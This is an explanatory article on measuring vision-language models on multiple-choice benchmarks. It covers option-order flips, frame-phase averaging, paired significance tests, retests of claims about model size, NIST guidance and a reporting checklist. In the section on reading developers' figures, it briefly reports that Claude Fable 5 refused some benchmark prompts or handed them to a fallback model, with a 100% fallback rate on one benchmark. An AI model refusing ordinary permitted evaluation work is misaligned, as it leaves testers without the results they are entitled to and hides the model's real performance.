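In the 80-second clip, the three sets together contain a frame every 3.3 seconds. Suppose the model assigns the newspaper a probability of 0.55 and the umbrella 0.45 in two phases, but 0.10 and 0.90 in the third. Voting selects the newspaper, two to one, while averaging the probabilities selects the umbrella, 0.60 to 0.40. In the study, averaging scored 59.3% and voting 57.8% on the same runs.

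On 442 questions, Qwen3-VL scored 55.0% with one set of eight frames, 60.4% with PhaseFusion and 60.0% with a single run on 32 frames. In a stability test, shifting all the frames by half the gap between neighbouring frames in the combined set changed 18.2% of answers with eight frames, 13.3% with all 24 frames in one run, and 10.1% with PhaseFusion. Much of the improvement therefore comes from using more of the video, and PhaseFusion's averaging adds a smaller amount.

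The method takes about three times as long as one eight-frame run and slightly longer than one 24-frame run. It raised accuracy by 2.7 points when neighbouring phases were more than a second apart and not at all when they were closer, so it is mainly worth using on long videos. It also needs the model's probabilities, and it doesn't make answers less sensitive to option order, since the flip rate across orders was 53.1% before and 53.4% after.

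### Flagging fragile answers from one run

Averaging over every option order soon takes a lot of computation, because five options allow 120 orders. Zhu and colleagues instead use the answer margin, the gap between the two most probable options in an ordinary run, to estimate which answers would change if the options were reordered. Much as in text models, items with smaller margins were more likely to flip. When an item that flipped was randomly paired with one that did not, the flipped item had the smaller margin 83% of the time. The margin predicted correctness less well, at about 70%.

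An evaluator could flag the fifth of items with the smallest margins. In the study, 89.6% of these items flipped, compared with 48.5% of the rest. A flagged item is therefore very likely to be fragile, but flagging would miss most of the items that flip, because the flagged items accounted for only 31.6% of all flips. The cut-off has to be set separately for each model and benchmark because the size of the margins varies.

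Repeating only the flagged items to save money gained nothing in the study. Even a hypothetical selector given a list in advance of the items that would flip scored 0.4 points lower than spreading the runs equally over all items. The margin is more useful as a warning on individual answers than as a way to improve the score.

### A lead of two points

Suppose that model A scores 80% and model B scores 78% on the same 500 items. These totals hide the information that matters most for the comparison:

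| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 360 | 40 |
| **A wrong** | 30 | 70 |

The 430 items on which both models were right or both were wrong don't favour either model. The lead comes entirely from the other 70, which A won by 40 to 30. With *a* for the items that only A got right, *b* for those that only B got right, and *N* for all items, the lead and its standard error are

lead = (*a* − *b*) / *N* = 10/500 = 2 points

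standard error = √[*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²/*N*] / *N* = √69.8 / 500 ≈ 1.7 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from −1.3 to 5.3 points, so it includes the possibility that B is better. McNemar's test asks how often a split at least this uneven would occur if each of the 70 items were equally likely to favour either model. It uses

(*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*) = 100/70 ≈ 1.43,

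which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.23 (or 0.28 with the exact version of the test). Two equally good models would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. The lead is not established.

The same two scores could support the opposite conclusion if the item results were different. If A alone had been right on 12 items and B alone on 2, the lead would still be 2 points, but the exact p-value would be about 0.013. A reader who sees only the totals can't distinguish these cases, which is a strong reason to publish the result for every item.

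If the models still disagreed on 14% of items and A's true lead were 2 points, an evaluator would need about 2,700 items for an 80% chance of a significant result. Many benchmarks have too few items to detect a two-point gap reliably. This calculation also assumes that the items are independent. Video-MME has 2,700 questions about 900 videos, and a model that misreads a video may miss all of its questions, so an evaluator should treat each video as one unit when computing the standard error.

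AI 800-3 (February 2026), another document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the particular items in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of items like them. If each model gives the same answers every time it is run, A is certainly better on these 500 items, by ten correct answers. It is still uncertain whether A would be better on another 500 items like them, which is usually what people want to know.

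### Averaging over option orders before the test

The test above uses one option order per item. To include several, the evaluator gives both models the same *K* orders of each item and first calculates one difference per item:

*d*(*i*) = share of orders in which A is right − share of orders in which B is right.

If model A answers item *i* correctly in five of six option orders and model B in three, *d*(*i*) is 5/6 − 3/6 = 0.33. A's lead is the average of *d*(*i*) over all *N* items, and its standard error is the standard deviation of *d*(*i*) divided by √*N*.

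Treating 500 items in six orders as 3,000 independent items can make a lead look much more certain than it is. Suppose each model gave the same answers in every order. The six runs would contain no more information than one, but counting each item six times would raise the counts from 40 and 30 to 240 and 180 and lower McNemar's p-value from 0.23 to 0.003.

Averaging over option orders makes the comparison more precise when order affects the answers, but the gain is limited. Suppose that a third of the variance in the example comes from option order. Six orders would lower the standard error from 1.7 to about 1.4 points, and a thousand orders would barely lower it further, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of items. After a handful of orders, extra money is better spent on more items.

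### Retesting a claim about larger models

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (October 2026) show how a retest can change a striking result. They looked for types of question on which a smaller model beats a larger one from the same family. They ran 19 open models on eight benchmarks. For each pair of models, they counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracted those that only the larger one got right. The smaller model led by at least five questions in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, and the larger model did so in 5,000.

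Eight of the ten strongest cases came from BLINK, and the researchers tested six of these again with the options in other orders. In one, the models had to choose which of two pieces completes a picture:

| Run (150 questions) | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Only the small model right | Only the large model right | Net lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order, run again | 80.7% | 60.7% | 40 | 10 | 30 questions |
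| Reversed order | 76.0% | 70.0% | 29 | 20 | 9 questions |

The lead shrank from 20 percentage points to 6 when the options were reversed. McNemar's test on the second row alone gives a p-value of about 0.20, so someone who had used only that order would have had little reason to report a difference.

Averaging the two rows covers both possible orders and gives the smaller model a 13-point lead. The standard error of that average can't exceed the average of the two separate standard errors, about 4.5 points, so the lead is still distinguishable from zero, although its size differs from the original estimate. A fair report would give the 13-point average alongside the result for each order.

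The smaller model stayed ahead in all six cases and every order. But Saxena and colleagues reran the original order on different hardware, and this alone changed net leads by up to 11 questions, even though the models always chose the most probable token. In 243 of the 375 cases, the net lead was below ten questions. Net leads would probably vary less between runs on smaller sets of questions, but in many of these weaker cases the lead may disappear if measured again. The six retested cases don't show whether this would happen, because they were among the strongest.

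One of the six also shows why it's important to check the scores as well as the paired test. On four-option questions about detecting fake images, a 2-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 model beat the 30-billion-parameter version by 23.5% to 2.3%. Guessing would score 25%, so the smaller model's win isn't evidence that it can do the task. The larger model scored far below chance because it is doing something systematically wrong.

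### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published a draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models and AI agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reports that the draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors. A letter from Princeton researchers, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), quotes or describes several of its other requests:

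- Document the settings of the evaluation, including how many times the model attempts each item.
- Account for two sources of uncertainty, the randomness of the model's replies and the choice of items.
- Recognise that the statistics may leave out other sources, such as the prompt format.
- Consider publishing results for each item as well as the totals.
- Qualify the claims that people will base on the score.

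This would stop someone from presenting the two-point lead above as a fact. It might not reveal an order effect, because the statistics may leave out sources such as option order and frame phase. The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats repeated attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repetition to be a basic requirement and use five runs per task themselves. Their evidence comes from AI agents rather than visual questions, but the high flip rates on video questions support the same conclusion.

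*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, advises evaluators to mark every model's output by the same rules, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. It also asks evaluators to record each change to the procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, including when a lead is large enough to conclude that one model beats another.

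NIST has also begun testing vision-language models on data that their developers haven't seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported in July 2026. Unseen data protects against memorised answers, but the evaluator still has to check whether a model's answers change with the option order.

### Reading a developer's figures

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the areas in which the two models improved. To test this claim, a reader needs the benchmark and version, the number of items and the settings of the run. The settings matter more than they used to because one product name can cover several configurations. For example, the title of a page by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, includes two settings, the maximum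 reasoning effort and the default fallback.

A fallback is a second model that answers when safeguards stop the first. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report on the earlier Claude Fable 5, describes independent testers who could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some prompts or the service passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. A score that includes fallback answers partly measures the second model, so it should be reported with the share of items that went to the fallback. Before comparing image scores for Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, a reader should check that each announcement gives the effort level, any fallback, any tools for cropping or enlarging images, and the number of option orders.

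When a developer publishes only totals, a rough check is still possible. With accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *N* items, and ignoring that both models answered the same items, the standard error of the difference is

√{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *N*}.

This estimate is usually too large, because models tend to get the same items wrong, so a lead that passes this check is fairly safe. For the 80% and 78% in the example, it gives 2.6 points instead of 1.7. Saxena and colleagues point out that in the developers' report on Qwen3-VL, the 8-billion-parameter model beats the 32-billion-parameter one on BLINK by 69.1% to 67.3%. With BLINK's 1,901 items, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so the totals don't show that the smaller model is better, though item-level results might.

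### A reporting checklist

A report on a multiple-choice visual benchmark should let a reader repeat the run and judge a lead. It needs to include:

- **Model:** the exact version, the dates of the run, the reasoning effort, the temperature (or a note that the service doesn't accept one), and the share of refusals and fallbacks.
- **Input:** the full prompt with its label format, the image size and compression, and for video the number of frames and their phase.
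- **Items:** the number of items, the number of options, chance accuracy, and any items removed, with the reason.
- **Scoring:** the rule for extracting answers, the share of unreadable replies, and whether the score comes from one order, an average or circular evaluation.
- **Stability:** the flip rate, the number of orders behind it, and the re-run floor for the same number of runs.
- **Use of the image:** accuracy without the images, and the results of harmless and decisive changes to them.
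- **Comparison:** the lead with its confidence interval, from a paired test on per-item averages, and a file with every answer.

For a benchmark of 1,000 items, these are the model calls for a short and a full version of the checks:

| Check | Short version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Identical re-runs | 1,000 (one) | 5,000 (five) |
| Other option orders | 1,000 (one) | 5,000 (five) |
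| Other ordinary prompt formats | – | 2,000 (two) |
| No images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless image change | – | 1,000 |
| Decisive image change, on 200 items | – | 200 |
| No options | – | 1,000, plus 2,000 calls to two judges |
| **Total for the tested model** | **4,000** | **16,200** |

Two more frame phases for a video benchmark would add 2,000 calls. A call with 1,500 input and 500 output tokens costs about 3 cents at Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2 ($8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens). The short version would then cost about $130 and the full version about $520, not counting the judges. If the model generates 10,000 reasoning tokens before each answer, the totals rise to about $1,650 and $6,700.

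The short version can detect a serious problem but will understate it. In the data of Zhu and colleagues, answers flipped on 25.3% of items with two orders, 48.8% with six and 54.0% with ten. An evaluator who can't run the full version can do the five identical repeats on a random 200 items instead of all 1,000, which saves 4,000 calls. If the floor is around 10%, that sample estimates it to within about 4 percentage points. The evaluator can then compare that estimate with the flip rate for the same 200 items.
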